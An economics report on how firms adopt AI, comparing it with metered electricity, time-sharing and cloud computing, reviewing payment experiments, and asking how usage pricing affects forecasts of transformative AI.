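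In the EU, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2025. National figures ranged from 5.2 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Some national statistics offices have since published 2026 figures. The table uses Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) for Germany, Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) for Finland, and Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) for Latvia. The last column gives the speed, b, in the logistic formula, assuming that every firm will eventually use AI.

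| Country | 2025 | 2026 | Speed (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 0.51 |
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 0.69 |
| Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% | 0.49 |

The Census Bureau's figures since November 2025 also imply a speed of about 0.5. At that rate, AI would go from a quarter of firms to three quarters in 4.4 years, compared with about 15 years for the cloud in the EU. One year of growth is weak evidence for a forecast, but the difference is large. The payment method can't explain the difference, because firms could pay by use for both technologies and needed little equipment of their own for either. AI was probably easier to start using, since an employee could type a question into a web page, while a firm had to move files or programs to the cloud.

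Small firms also lag behind large ones in adopting AI. In Willison's averages of six Census surveys up to early October 2026, 40.7 per cent of American businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent in each size group with fewer than 50. In Latvia the shares were 62.9 per cent for large firms and 15.3 per cent for small ones. As with the cloud, part of the gap comes from the way surveys count large firms. Small firms can try AI for free, so the price of equipment is unlikely to be holding them back.

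### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues questioned senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The financial technology company Ramp looks at what its business customers buy, as described in FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The Real-Time Population Survey, reported in Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026), and a Gallup poll, reported in Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026), cover American workers instead.

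| Survey | Reported by | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | Kent Applied | The business used AI in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Benaich | The business paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Executives in four countries, November 2025–January 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues | An executive says the firm uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Benaich | A respondent says the organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |
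| Real-Time Population Survey, May 2026 | Nordqvist | A worker uses generative AI for their job | 45.2% |
| Gallup, April–June 2026 | Kemp | A worker uses AI in their role | 52% |

Much of the difference between the Census Bureau's and McKinsey's adoption figures comes from firm size. Suppose an economy has 80 firms with 10 workers each, of which 12 use AI, and 20 firms with 100 workers each, of which 8 use it. Then 20 per cent of the firms use AI, but they employ 33 per cent of the workers. The Census Bureau gives a tiny shop the same weight as a large employer, while 36 per cent of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

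Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyse answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10 per cent of those asked. They report that 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

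Workers can also use AI when their employer has not adopted it. In the same survey, workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, 5 points more than the share of firms that used it in a business function. Some firms used AI in a function but reported no use by workers, so more than 5 per cent of firms must have had workers using AI without using it in any business function. Gallup, quoted by HR Dive, suggests that some employees use personal AI tools or don't know what their organisation has adopted.

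Adoption estimates also depend on how often someone must use AI to be counted. Gallup counts anyone who uses it at least a few times a year as a user, but only 15 per cent of workers use it daily. Some respondents may also exaggerate their use because they think it makes a good impression, according to TechInformed's summary of a Federal Reserve note.

### How much work AI does

Many more UK firms now use AI, but few use it extensively. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 12 per cent in September 2023 to about 35 per cent in June 2026. Over the same period, the average number of kinds of AI that each of these users had adopted, such as language models or image processing, rose from about 1.4 to about 1.6. This is a crude measure of depth, since a firm that ran everything on one language model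 would score 1. ONS therefore asked businesses directly how extensively they used AI in its June survey, which 38,637 businesses answered. Only 10 per cent of the users with at least ten employees said they used AI extensively, which is about 3.5 per cent of all businesses of that size.

American firms also use AI narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In the Real-Time Population Survey, workers used generative AI for 6.3 per cent of all working hours in May 2026. If the workers who use it work the same hours as other people, they spend about 14 per cent of their working time with it, or five to six hours of a 40-hour week.

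The time saved is smaller, at 1.6 per cent of all working hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2 per cent a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. If workers had turned every saved hour into extra output, the rise in time saved would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth over that year. But workers estimate these savings themselves, and nobody knows how much of the saved time they use productively.

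In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 per cent of executives said AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. This is compatible with the workers' estimates, because a firm's sales per employee can easily change by a few per cent for other reasons. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

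Several studies find that heavier use goes with better results. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) found higher output per worker where AI adoption was higher, using a method that removes lasting differences like those in the studies of cotton mills and the cloud. In Gallup's poll, 45 per cent of those who used AI for one or two purposes said it made them more productive, compared with 90 per cent of those who used it for seven or more. Neither result shows that broader use causes the gain. Kemp points out that people who get more from AI have more reason to look for further uses.

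Few firms seem to have reorganised their work enough to change how many people they need. The ONS found that among British businesses using AI to improve their operations, 63 per cent had kept the same headcount, 6 per cent had cut it and 1 per cent had increased it. In the American data, job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in many functions and invested in their operations. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds no clear link between individual workers' use of AI and job cuts after adjusting for those differences. This is consistent with staffing changes depending on a decision to reorganise rather than on employees' access to the tools.

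### What slows deeper use

Firms mention other obstacles at least as often as the price of AI. ONS's earlier research found that the most common obstacles were difficulty finding a use for AI, cost and lack of expertise. In June 2026, about 18 per cent of businesses with 100 to 249 employees said lack of expertise had delayed them. Between 7 and 14 per cent of businesses, depending on their size, mentioned cost, which could mean the supplier's bill or the staff time needed to set up the software.

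Only 11 per cent of British businesses with at least ten employees said that more than half of their staff had received any training in AI. The ONS also reports that firms with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt AI, so good management could account for some of the apparent gains from AI, as with North Carolina's cotton mills.

Poorly organised data is another obstacle, as Appel and colleagues suggested for complex tasks. In a survey of 1,600 leaders of small and medium-sized firms in 28 countries, nearly half said that responsibility for their data was too fragmented for them to expand their use of AI. Only 9 per cent had fully built AI into their daily operations. Business of Tech's *Your Subscription Became a Meter* reports these figures and SAS's funding of the research. SAS sells data software, so it has an interest in the finding.

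A British survey without that sponsor also found that few firms use AI deeply. Of 1,320 small firms, 21 per cent used AI regularly and 6 per cent had built it into daily work across the business, according to SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*. Cost, a lack of skills and a lack of trust held the others back.

Trust matters most where mistakes are expensive. A firm usually has to answer to its customers for AI's errors, so an employee must check the work. If AI drafts a contract in one minute instead of an hour, but a lawyer needs 40 minutes to check it, the firm saves only 19 minutes. Cheaper tokens would not increase that saving, but a model reliable enough to need only ten minutes of checking would raise it to 49. British firms mentioned regulation less often than cost or expertise, so it seems to be a smaller obstacle for most of them.

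### Free tools, licences and tokens

Firms and their employees get access to AI in four main ways. Many chatbots have a free version, usually with limits on use. An individual can pay a flat monthly subscription for higher limits. A firm can buy a licence for each employee, or connect a model to its own software and pay by the token.

A licence costs the same however much people use it. If a firm buys $20 monthly licences for 100 employees and only 52 use them, it pays $2,000 a month, or about $38 per user. Paying by the token would cost less if most employees asked only a few questions. At 13.7 cents each, the earlier estimate for a request with a lot of hidden reasoning, $20 buys 146 requests, or about seven per working day. Employees who make more requests than that cost less under a licence, unless it limits their use.

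No survey shows how much of AI's spread came through each of these channels, but free access was clearly important. ONS found that free software was the most common way to get AI in manufacturing, retail and wholesale, hospitality, and administrative services. Businesses in construction, information and communication, and professional services more often bought software or a ready-made service. The answers don't show whether businesses paid by subscription or by token.

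The timing of adoption is also evidence against the idea that pay-per-use pricing drove it. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 by the token since 2020, but Ramp's measure of adoption jumped only after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022. ChatGPT was free to try, needed no programmer and ran on a better model, so price was only one of several changes. Ramp counts only firms that pay, and many of the new customers were probably buying flat subscriptions, since these needed no programmer either.

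Free tools also let people learn about AI in their own time. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* shows that 54.8 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI outside work in the second quarter of 2026. An employee who has learned at home how to write good prompts costs the firm less to train. Free access therefore lowers the cost of learning, L, as well as the price, p, in the threshold formula.

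Metering itself therefore probably contributed little to most of AI's rapid spread in simple uses. Not having to make a capital purchase could still have been essential. Users don't need to buy a server whether they use free access, subscriptions, licences or tokens, and AI would surely have spread more slowly if every firm had needed one.

Appel and colleagues found that 77 per cent of business use through Anthropic's API, which charges by the token, was automation, meaning that the model completed a task with little human involvement. The share was about half for conversations in the company's chatbot. This doesn't show that metering encourages automation, because the two products suit different tasks. A firm that wants software to process thousands of invoices needs an API, while somebody who wants help with a letter will open the chatbot. If firms automate more as they adopt AI more deeply,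 token costs will matter more to them.

### From subscriptions to usage billing

Agents have made flat prices harder to sustain. In Anthropic's example, a coding agent cost 58 cents for an hour's work, so $20 pays for about 34 hours. A programmer who ran three such agents for eight hours a day would use up those hours in about a day and a half. Suppliers presumably pay less than list price to run the models, but a flat subscription would still lose money on such customers.

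By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the software platform GitHub had moved some services from flat subscriptions to usage-based billing, according to Forrester research described by Business of Tech. Microsoft instead added a more expensive licence that includes its Copilot assistant and security tools.

Many office tools combine the two methods. Zoom charges $20 per user per month for its AI assistant, and the price includes a number of AI credits. In general, a plan with an allowance and a charge for extra use costs

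bill = F + p × max(0, q − q₀)

where F is the fixed fee, q₀ is the allowance, and p is the price of each unit beyond it. Suppose a $20 licence includes 200 requests a month and each further request costs 10 cents. An employee who makes 150 requests costs the firm $20, and one who makes 500 costs $50.

This kind of plan lets beginners experiment without tracking their usage, but the employees who use AI most, and who may be most likely to discover better ways of working, have to pay for each additional attempt. Some firms may not notice the change because the bill still shows a price per employee. Business of Tech makes this point strongly, but it writes for companies that could earn money by monitoring their clients' AI bills.

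Forrester advises customers to track what they spend on tokens, set limits and send easy requests to cheaper models, but this doesn't show what customers have done. Budgets offer some indirect evidence. In a Forrester survey of more than 2,600 business and technology decision-makers, 80 per cent expected their software and AI budgets to rise. They could be planning to use more AI or simply to pay more for it.

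The new bills do not appear to have driven firms away altogether. More than half of the businesses in Ramp's index were paying for AI in September 2026, and FRED Blog describes a steady rise since the jump that followed ChatGPT. But a firm that had halved its use would still count as a customer. Although Anthropic had moved some of its services to usage billing, it overtook OpenAI during 2026 as the supplier that the most businesses paid, so customers evidently had other reasons to choose it.

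### Who pays for the data centres

Pay-per-use pricing moves the cost of equipment from the customer to the supplier, which must buy chips and buildings before it knows how much customers will use them. In the earlier example of a server that costs $200,000 a year, a million tokens cost the supplier 40 cents if the server is busy 80 per cent of the time, and 79 cents if it is busy 40 per cent of the time. The supplier now bears the risk of idle servers and has to recover that cost through its prices.

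Business of Tech cites a report in The Next Web that spending on AI equipment is squeezing the biggest technology companies' cash flow and profit margins, which could lead them to raise prices. IBM faced a similar problem in 1966, when it sold shares to help pay for the machines it rented out.

When supply is scarce, a supplier can keep a flat price and limit how much each customer uses, or make customers wait, so Business of Tech goes a little too far in arguing that scarcity forces suppliers to charge by the unit. Such rationing hides part of the harm from a shortage, because a firm that reaches a limit halfway through a job loses working time that doesn't appear on its bill.

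Computer Weekly found signs of scarcity at Microsoft's cloud business, including limits on capacity and the withdrawal of services in some regions. Business of Tech reports that some customers responded by spreading their work across several suppliers. That protects a firm when one supplier runs short, but doesn't help much if they all do.

Local opposition could make shortages last longer. New York's governor paused state permits for new large data centres for up to a year, the first such statewide pause in the country. Business of Tech also reports that candidates have won local races by campaigning against data centres. Suppliers can still build elsewhere, so this opposition may do more to raise costs and delay particular projects than to stop growth.

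A shortage of capacity would slow deep use long before it stopped firms from trying AI. A supplier that turned down the 2-million-token agent task in the earlier example could use the same capacity to give a thousand beginners their first answers.

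## Comparing the cases: does paying by use shorten the lag?

Firms could buy factory electricity, time-sharing, cloud computing and AI by the unit, yet these technologies spread at very different speeds.

| | Factory electricity | Time-sharing | Cloud computing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial sale | 1882 | 1965 | 2006 | 2020 |
| Metered access common | About 1917 | About 1970 | About 2018 | Unknown |
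| Years to half of the market | 36 | Never counted | 18 | 20% after 5 years |
| Years to gains at some users | 19 | Not measured | 9 or fewer | 6 or fewer, on weak evidence |
| Years to a gain across industry | 37 | None seen after 22 | Not measured | None clear after 6 |
| Who paid for the equipment | Utilities for power stations and lines, factories for motors and wiring | Supplier, except for terminals | Supplier | Supplier |

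The starting dates are the opening of the New York power station, the first commercial time-sharing services, Amazon's first rental of servers by the hour, and OpenAI's first sale of access to GPT-3. Metered access counts as common once about a quarter of the market uses it. Purchased electricity reached that share of factory power around 1917, and 24 per cent of EU firms paid for cloud services in 2018, though many paid a flat fee. The date when time-sharing became common is a guess based on the number of suppliers. Surveys of AI use don't separate customers who pay by the token from people with free or flat-fee tools.

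The halfway dates, 1918 for electricity and 2024 for the cloud, are estimates based on steady growth between survey years. The electricity figure is a share of horsepower, so large factories count for more, while the cloud figure is a share of firms, so a firm that pays only for email counts as much as any other adopter. The 36-year figure for electricity also includes power that factories generated themselves. Purchased current alone took 47 years, until 1929, to drive half of factory capacity.

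The two productivity rows should be read separately. Engineers were reporting gains from electric drive by 1901, but productivity across manufacturing surged only after 1919. Comparing the cloud's nine years with electricity's 37 would therefore mean comparing selected firms with a whole sector. The 22 years for time-sharing run to 1987, when Solow could find no sign of computers of any kind in the productivity statistics.

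The lag also depends on the starting date. The cloud took 18 years to reach half of firms, or 59 if it counts as a revival of time-sharing. The fairest comparison is between the cloud and AI in the EU, where surveys covered firms of the same size. The cloud had reached 18 per cent of these firms eight years after its first sale, and AI had reached 20 per cent after five.

### Do metered technologies spread faster?

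We can't tell from the four cases alone whether paying by use shortens the lag, because users paid by use in all of them. A better test is to compare them with technologies that users bought.

The largest set of comparable figures comes from economists who study how technologies spread between countries. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated an adoption lag for 15 technologies in up to 166 countries, meaning the years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Adoption dates are rarely on record, so they inferred them from the shape of the growth in use. Leaving out the terms for national income, their equation is

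m(t) = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − T)

where m(t) is the logarithm of use in year t and T is the year of adoption. The last term grows quickly at first and then flattens. Ten years after adoption it rises five times as fast as it does fifty years after, so a country whose use is still climbing steeply must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, the method gives an adoption year of 1813 for the United States, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, which makes the American lag 25 years.

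The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the 2010 version of the article. Technologies invented ten years later had lags 4.3 years shorter, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. The trend therefore began long before the cloud, and it covers technologies that people bought, rented or paid for by the unit. Similarly, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries caught up with one another three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

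In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo later applied a similar method to 31 technologies. The table gives the average lags from both studies, in years.

| Technology | Invented | How users typically paid | Comin and Hobijn | Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | By the unit, or for their own generator | 57 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | Purchase | 46 | 39 |
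| Trucks | 1885 | Purchase | 40 | 38 |
| Tractors | 1892 | Purchase | Not covered | 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | Purchase | 14 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | Purchase, plus charges for calls | 15 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | Subscription, or by the minute | 8 | 6 |

In both studies, electricity arrived about ten or more years later than cars and trucks, and the general trend explains only about one of those years. If metering made a large difference, electricity should have arrived sooner. Mobile phones, whose owners often paid for each call, arrived no sooner than personal computers (PCs), which had no meter.

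Tractors point the other way, since farmers bought them and they arrived later than electricity. The averages also cover different countries for each technology, and Comin and Hobijn got usable estimates for only 836 of their 1,278 country-technology pairs. These figures could easily hide a modest effect of metering.

The lags also combine late release with slow adoption. In Comin and Hobijn's model, producers rent all their equipment, and the delay arises because a supplier must first pay a fixed cost to bring each new version of a technology into the country. This is an assumption, not a finding, but it shows how a long lag could occur even if no user had to buy a machine.

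Metering also does not seem to have stopped poorer countries from falling further behind in depth of use, the trend that Comin and Mestieri found. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies that had adopted electricity used it about 46 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. For PCs, the figure was about 50 per cent. Developing economies do much better on mobile networks, but those figures measure how many people are within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

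Smartphones show even more clearly that people can adopt a technology quickly when they have to buy it. More than half of American adults had one by 2013, six years after the first iPhone went on sale. Many customers paid for the phone over a two-year contract, but they owed the full price even if they stopped using it.

PCs and smartphones could spread without pay-per-use pricing because they were cheap compared with what they did for their owners. In the threshold model, a machine that costs a tenth as much is worth buying for a tenth of the work. Cheaper equipment and pay-per-use pricing therefore both reduce the amount of work needed to justify adoption, and pay-per-use pricing should matter only where equipment remains expensive. PCs also took customers away from time-sharing, even though time-sharing charged by use.

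### What else changed with the meter

In all four cases, the metered service also became cheaper and better, and its suppliers could reach customers over a network that already existed, at least in part.

| Case | Lower unit cost | Network | Better product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electricity | American rates halved between 1900 and 1929 | Lines that already served lighting and street railways | Small motors for individual machines |
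| Time-sharing | Computing became cheaper every year | Telephone lines | Answers within minutes, and later ready-made programs |
| Cloud computing | Amazon's virtual machines halved in price between 2009 and 2016 | The internet, and later fibre | Servers that start within seconds |
| AI | The lowest input prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2025 | The internet and existing cloud accounts | Far more capable models |

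Prices can fall whether people buy a technology or pay for it by use. According to *diffusion of new technologies* (2011), a blog post that quotes its author's book on biotechnology, the prices of electricity and motor vehicles both fell tenfold in the seven decades or so after their introduction. Both fell by about 3 per cent a year, although most households paid for electricity by the unit and drivers bought their cars.

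A little algebra shows why the four histories can't separate these causes. Suppose that the lag in case i depends on metering (M), the fall in unit cost (C), the network (N) and the quality of the product (Q):

lag_i = a + bM_i + cC_i + dN_i + eQ_i

M equals 1 in all four cases, so a and b appear only as the sum a + b. If that sum is 40 years, metering might have cut 20 years from a starting point of 60, or nothing from a starting point of 40, and the four lags would be the same. Adding PCs as a fifth case, with M equal to 0, does not solve the problem, because the equation would then have five unknowns and five observations and could fit almost any set of lags perfectly.

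More cases would help, provided researchers did not choose them for their success. Electricity, the cloud and AI are well known because they spread. Metered services that failed to spread have left few records, and a comparison that omits them will make metering look more effective than it is.

### Experiments on the way people pay

Experiments avoid this problem by offering the same product to similar people on different terms. Most of the relevant ones took place in poor countries, where researchers can afford to subsidise a whole purchase.

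In the cleanest test, reported in *What Impedes Efficient Product Adoption?* (Levine and Cotterman, 2021), sales teams in Kampala, Uganda, offered a $7 charcoal cooking stove to 1,853 households, on terms that varied at random between neighbourhoods. If the stove halved a typical charcoal bill of $2.20 a week, it would pay for itself in less than seven weeks. Yet only 4 per cent of households agreed to buy it outright. When households could pay in instalments and return the stove at any time, 26 per cent took it. A free trial followed by a single payment led to sales at 29 per cent of homes, and a free trial followed by instalments led to sales at 46 per cent.

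The teams would have had to cut the price by about 62 per cent to sell that many stoves for cash. *What Impedes Efficient Adoption of Products?* reports an even larger effect from a second trial, in which the combined offer raised sales of a wood-burning stove in rural Uganda from 5 to 57 per cent.

Both the value of waiting and the difficulty of finding cash could explain these results. However, only 4 per cent of the Kampala households reported that they had been refused a loan or had been afraid to ask for one. Many may simply have disliked paying the full price at once. The offers also differed from true pay-per-use pricing, because a household paid the same instalments however often it cooked, and owned the stove at the end.

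Small firms respond in much the same way. Zhang, Shu and Oluoch (2025), in *Credit and Demand for Green Energy*, offered solar lamps on credit to 746 business owners in the Kenyan city of Nakuru. Without a subsidy, 4 per cent bought one. A subsidy on the down payment raised this by about 12 percentage points. The average buyer's subsidy came to only 3 per cent of the total price but 45 per cent of the down payment, so the down payment evidently mattered more than the total price.

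Six months later, the owners who had received this subsidy had not changed how they ran their businesses. Another group could choose to apply the subsidy to the down payment or to the early instalments. Their purchases rose by 9 points, and they later opened on more days. Zhang and colleagues think the flexible offer attracted owners who were less short of money. If so, the offer that attracted the owners with the least cash also had the least effect on how owners worked.

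Firms can also spread their payments without a meter. *Asset-based Microfinance for Microenterprises*, by Bari, Malik and colleagues, studied small businesses in Pakistan that were offered hire-purchase, in which the customer pays in instalments and then owns the asset. These businesses could acquire equipment worth four times their previous borrowing limit. The study found large and lasting effects compared with businesses that were offered an interest-free loan. Some of the apparent benefit of metering may therefore come from credit.

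Renting is closer to paying by use. Among the Ugandan carpentry firms in *Achieving Scale Collectively* (2022), fewer than 10 per cent own a thickness planer, which costs about $4,000, or 18 months of average profits, but half rent one. This evidence is observational, and some renters might have bought a planer if none had been available to rent, but most could hardly have afforded one.

The main experiment on hire, reported in Caunedo and Kala's *Mechanizing Agriculture* (2021), covered 7,100 farmers in the Indian state of Karnataka. Some of them, chosen by lottery, received vouchers worth about two or three hours of tractor hire. The vouchers raised the share of farmers who rented from the company's hire centres by 30 percentage points, from a base that J-PAL's *Vouchers to Help Farmers Access Rental Equipment Markets in India* gives as 11 per cent. The farmers' total use of machinery also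 rose, by 1.4 hours an acre, so they were not merely switching from hiring their neighbours' machines.

A season's hire cost the average farmer 4.6 per cent of the price of the machinery, so about 22 seasons of hire would cost as much as buying it. But more than 80 per cent of the farmers already rented some equipment before the trial. The results therefore show what happens when hire becomes cheaper, but provide little evidence of what happens when it first becomes available.

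The extra machinery had no clear effect on output per acre. Farmers used it to prepare the land, which they already did by machine, and didn't extend it to planting or harvesting. They needed less labour, even for tasks they still did by hand, and their families spent less time on the farm. One season is a short time to reorganise a farm, so the trial can't show whether cheaper hire would have led to more mechanisation later.

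Prepaid electricity provides evidence on whether a running meter discourages use. The city of Cape Town moved more than 4,000 households from monthly bills to prepaid meters, in random order. Households paid by the unit under both systems, but now had to pay before using any electricity. Jack and Smith (2020) found in *Charging Ahead* that households used 14 per cent less electricity on prepaid meters, at least partly because they had become more sensitive to the price. The city still gained financially because it saved more on debt collection than it lost in sales. Prepayment could therefore make suppliers more willing to serve poor customers, even though it led those customers to use less.

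Flat rates can also slow adoption. *Providing Internet Access*, which reports on a trial of differently priced internet services, argues that flat rates slow the spread of broadband by making light users pay for heavy ones. A flat rate is most likely to put off customers who would use a service only a little.

None of these trials involved a firm adopting a general-purpose technology. A family can cook on a new stove the same evening, but for a company adopting networked computers, the hardware may be only a tenth of the total cost. The trials are therefore good evidence on whether easier payment brings in new users, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many firms it would bring in or what those firms would do next.

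The British tax allowance for buying equipment comes closer, since it changed firms' incentives to own servers and delayed the spread of the cloud by a little over a year. But most of those firms were deciding whether to own servers or use the cloud, not whether to use computers at all.

### What metering does to each lag

There is little evidence that metering shortens the release lag. Factories could buy generators before a power line reached them, so in many places metered electricity came after generators. An AI company can offer a new model to all its customers on the same day because it delivers the model over the internet, and it could do the same with a flat subscription.

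Metering very probably shortens the first-use lag for people and small firms that are short of cash or unsure of the benefit. The experiments support this well, and the threshold model and the value of waiting both predict it. The evidence for established firms is much weaker, and small European firms still lag well behind large ones in cloud use. Nobody has measured how many years metering saves them.

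The evidence on whether paying by use shortens the reorganisation lag is mixed, but most of it suggests that it does not. Chicago's factories could buy metered power from 1887, but the surge in manufacturing productivity did not begin until 32 years later. Farmers in Karnataka and shopkeepers in Nakuru got machines more easily but changed little about how they worked. The best evidence that paying by use does shorten the lag comes from young American factories that did better when they spent more on IT services. This suggests that metering is more helpful to firms that have not yet settled on a way of working than to those that must abandon an old one.

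Metering therefore matters most to a firm like the Ugandan carpenter's, which needs an expensive machine for a few hours at a time and already knows how to fit it into the job. New firms with uncertain demand are in a similar position if a network already reaches them. Metering matters least to a firm with steady work and a machine that still runs well, like the factories that kept their generators for decades. It also matters little where the equipment is already cheap, or where most of the expense is retraining staff and redesigning their work.

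## What this means for forecasts of transformative AI

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, a definition the funder Open Philanthropy popularised in 2016. Some economists and forecasters add a number, such as world output growing by 30 per cent a year, which would double it every 2.6 years. By either definition, an AI that could do every office job would not be transformative until people used it to do those jobs.

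Many forecasts predict when AI will be able to do certain work, which can be years before anybody uses it to do that work. The forecasting company FutureSearch, for example, compares researchers' predictions of when most purely cognitive labour will be "automatable", and admits that some of the predictions fit this definition only loosely. Pay-per-use pricing directly affects only the period between capability and use, because it changes how customers get access to models that already exist.

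### What the current forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project forecasts capability. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

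Lifland and colleagues take their main evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is close to 2^0.8. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The inputs include how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them and how many research tasks the company has automated. None of these inputs measures how widely customers use AI, so a change in how customers pay would not change these dates.

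The evidence from Anthropic is important but uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up in AI R&D ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that Anthropic commissioned the report, which came out two weeks before the company's planned stock market listing.

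A change in pricing can distort a capability forecast that relies on revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) proposed revenue as one way to estimate how much computing it will take to automate programming. If a supplier moves a programmer from a $20 monthly subscription to usage billing, and the same work then costs $200 a month, revenue from that customer grows tenfold even though the model hasn't improved.

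*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, reports members' predictions of when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The panel's "superforecasters", amateurs with strong forecasting records, gave 2047.

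This definition already includes the release lag, since the system must be on sale. It also allows a price that few firms would pay. If a professional costs $50 an hour, AI that does the same hour's work for $250 still counts. Even if that price halved every 1.55 years, the rate Du estimated for mid-priced models, the price would take 3.6 years to fall to $50.

In a separate forecast, the panel's experts gave, on average, a 70 per cent chance that AI's impact on society by 2040 would at least match that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Yet their AGI answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 (an 80 per cent chance that it arrives this century, multiplied by a 25 per cent chance that, if it does, it arrives by 2039). They evidently expect AI to have large effects well before it can do every office job.

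Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil debates Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040, though the phrase could mean either that AI is able to do all work or that it actually does all work. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil once expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth. The 2040 date is much nearer, but the two milestones may differ.

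| Forecast | Date or chance | Lags still to come |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | All three |
| AI Futures Project: beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | All three |
| Expert panel: AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 | First use and reorganisation |
| Expert panel: impact at least as large as electricity's | 70% by 2040 | None |
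| Erdil: better than any human expert after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | All three |
| Erdil: full automation | Median 2040 | Depends on the meaning |

### From a capability date to an economic one

A simple sum converts a capability forecast into an economic one:

full effect = capability date + release lag + first-use lag + reorganisation lag

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

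| Case | Capability | Release lag | First-use lag | Reorganisation lag | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2028 | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years | 2043 |
| First-use lag halves | 2028 | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 2041 |
| AI also speeds up reorganisation | 2028 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 2034 |

Halving the first-use lag, roughly what a strong believer in pay-per-use pricing might hope for, brings the date forward by two years. Removing the lag entirely would bring it forward by four years, to 2039, while faster reorganisation brings it forward by seven. A forecaster who is unsure whether the capability will arrive in 2028 or 2033 has more to gain from settling that question than from studying how customers pay.

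Adding the lags together probably makes the dates too late, because it assumes that each lag begins only when the last one ends. Firms are already using and learning from weaker models. If that experience saved them three of the ten years of reorganisation, the baseline estimate of 2043 would become 2040. AI could also count as transformative before it reaches its full effect. If the gains built up evenly over the full ten years, half would have arrived by 2038.

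### AI that can do a whole job

The largest saving in the example depends on AI making reorganisation faster. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They still expect its effects to be large. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) calls AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution.

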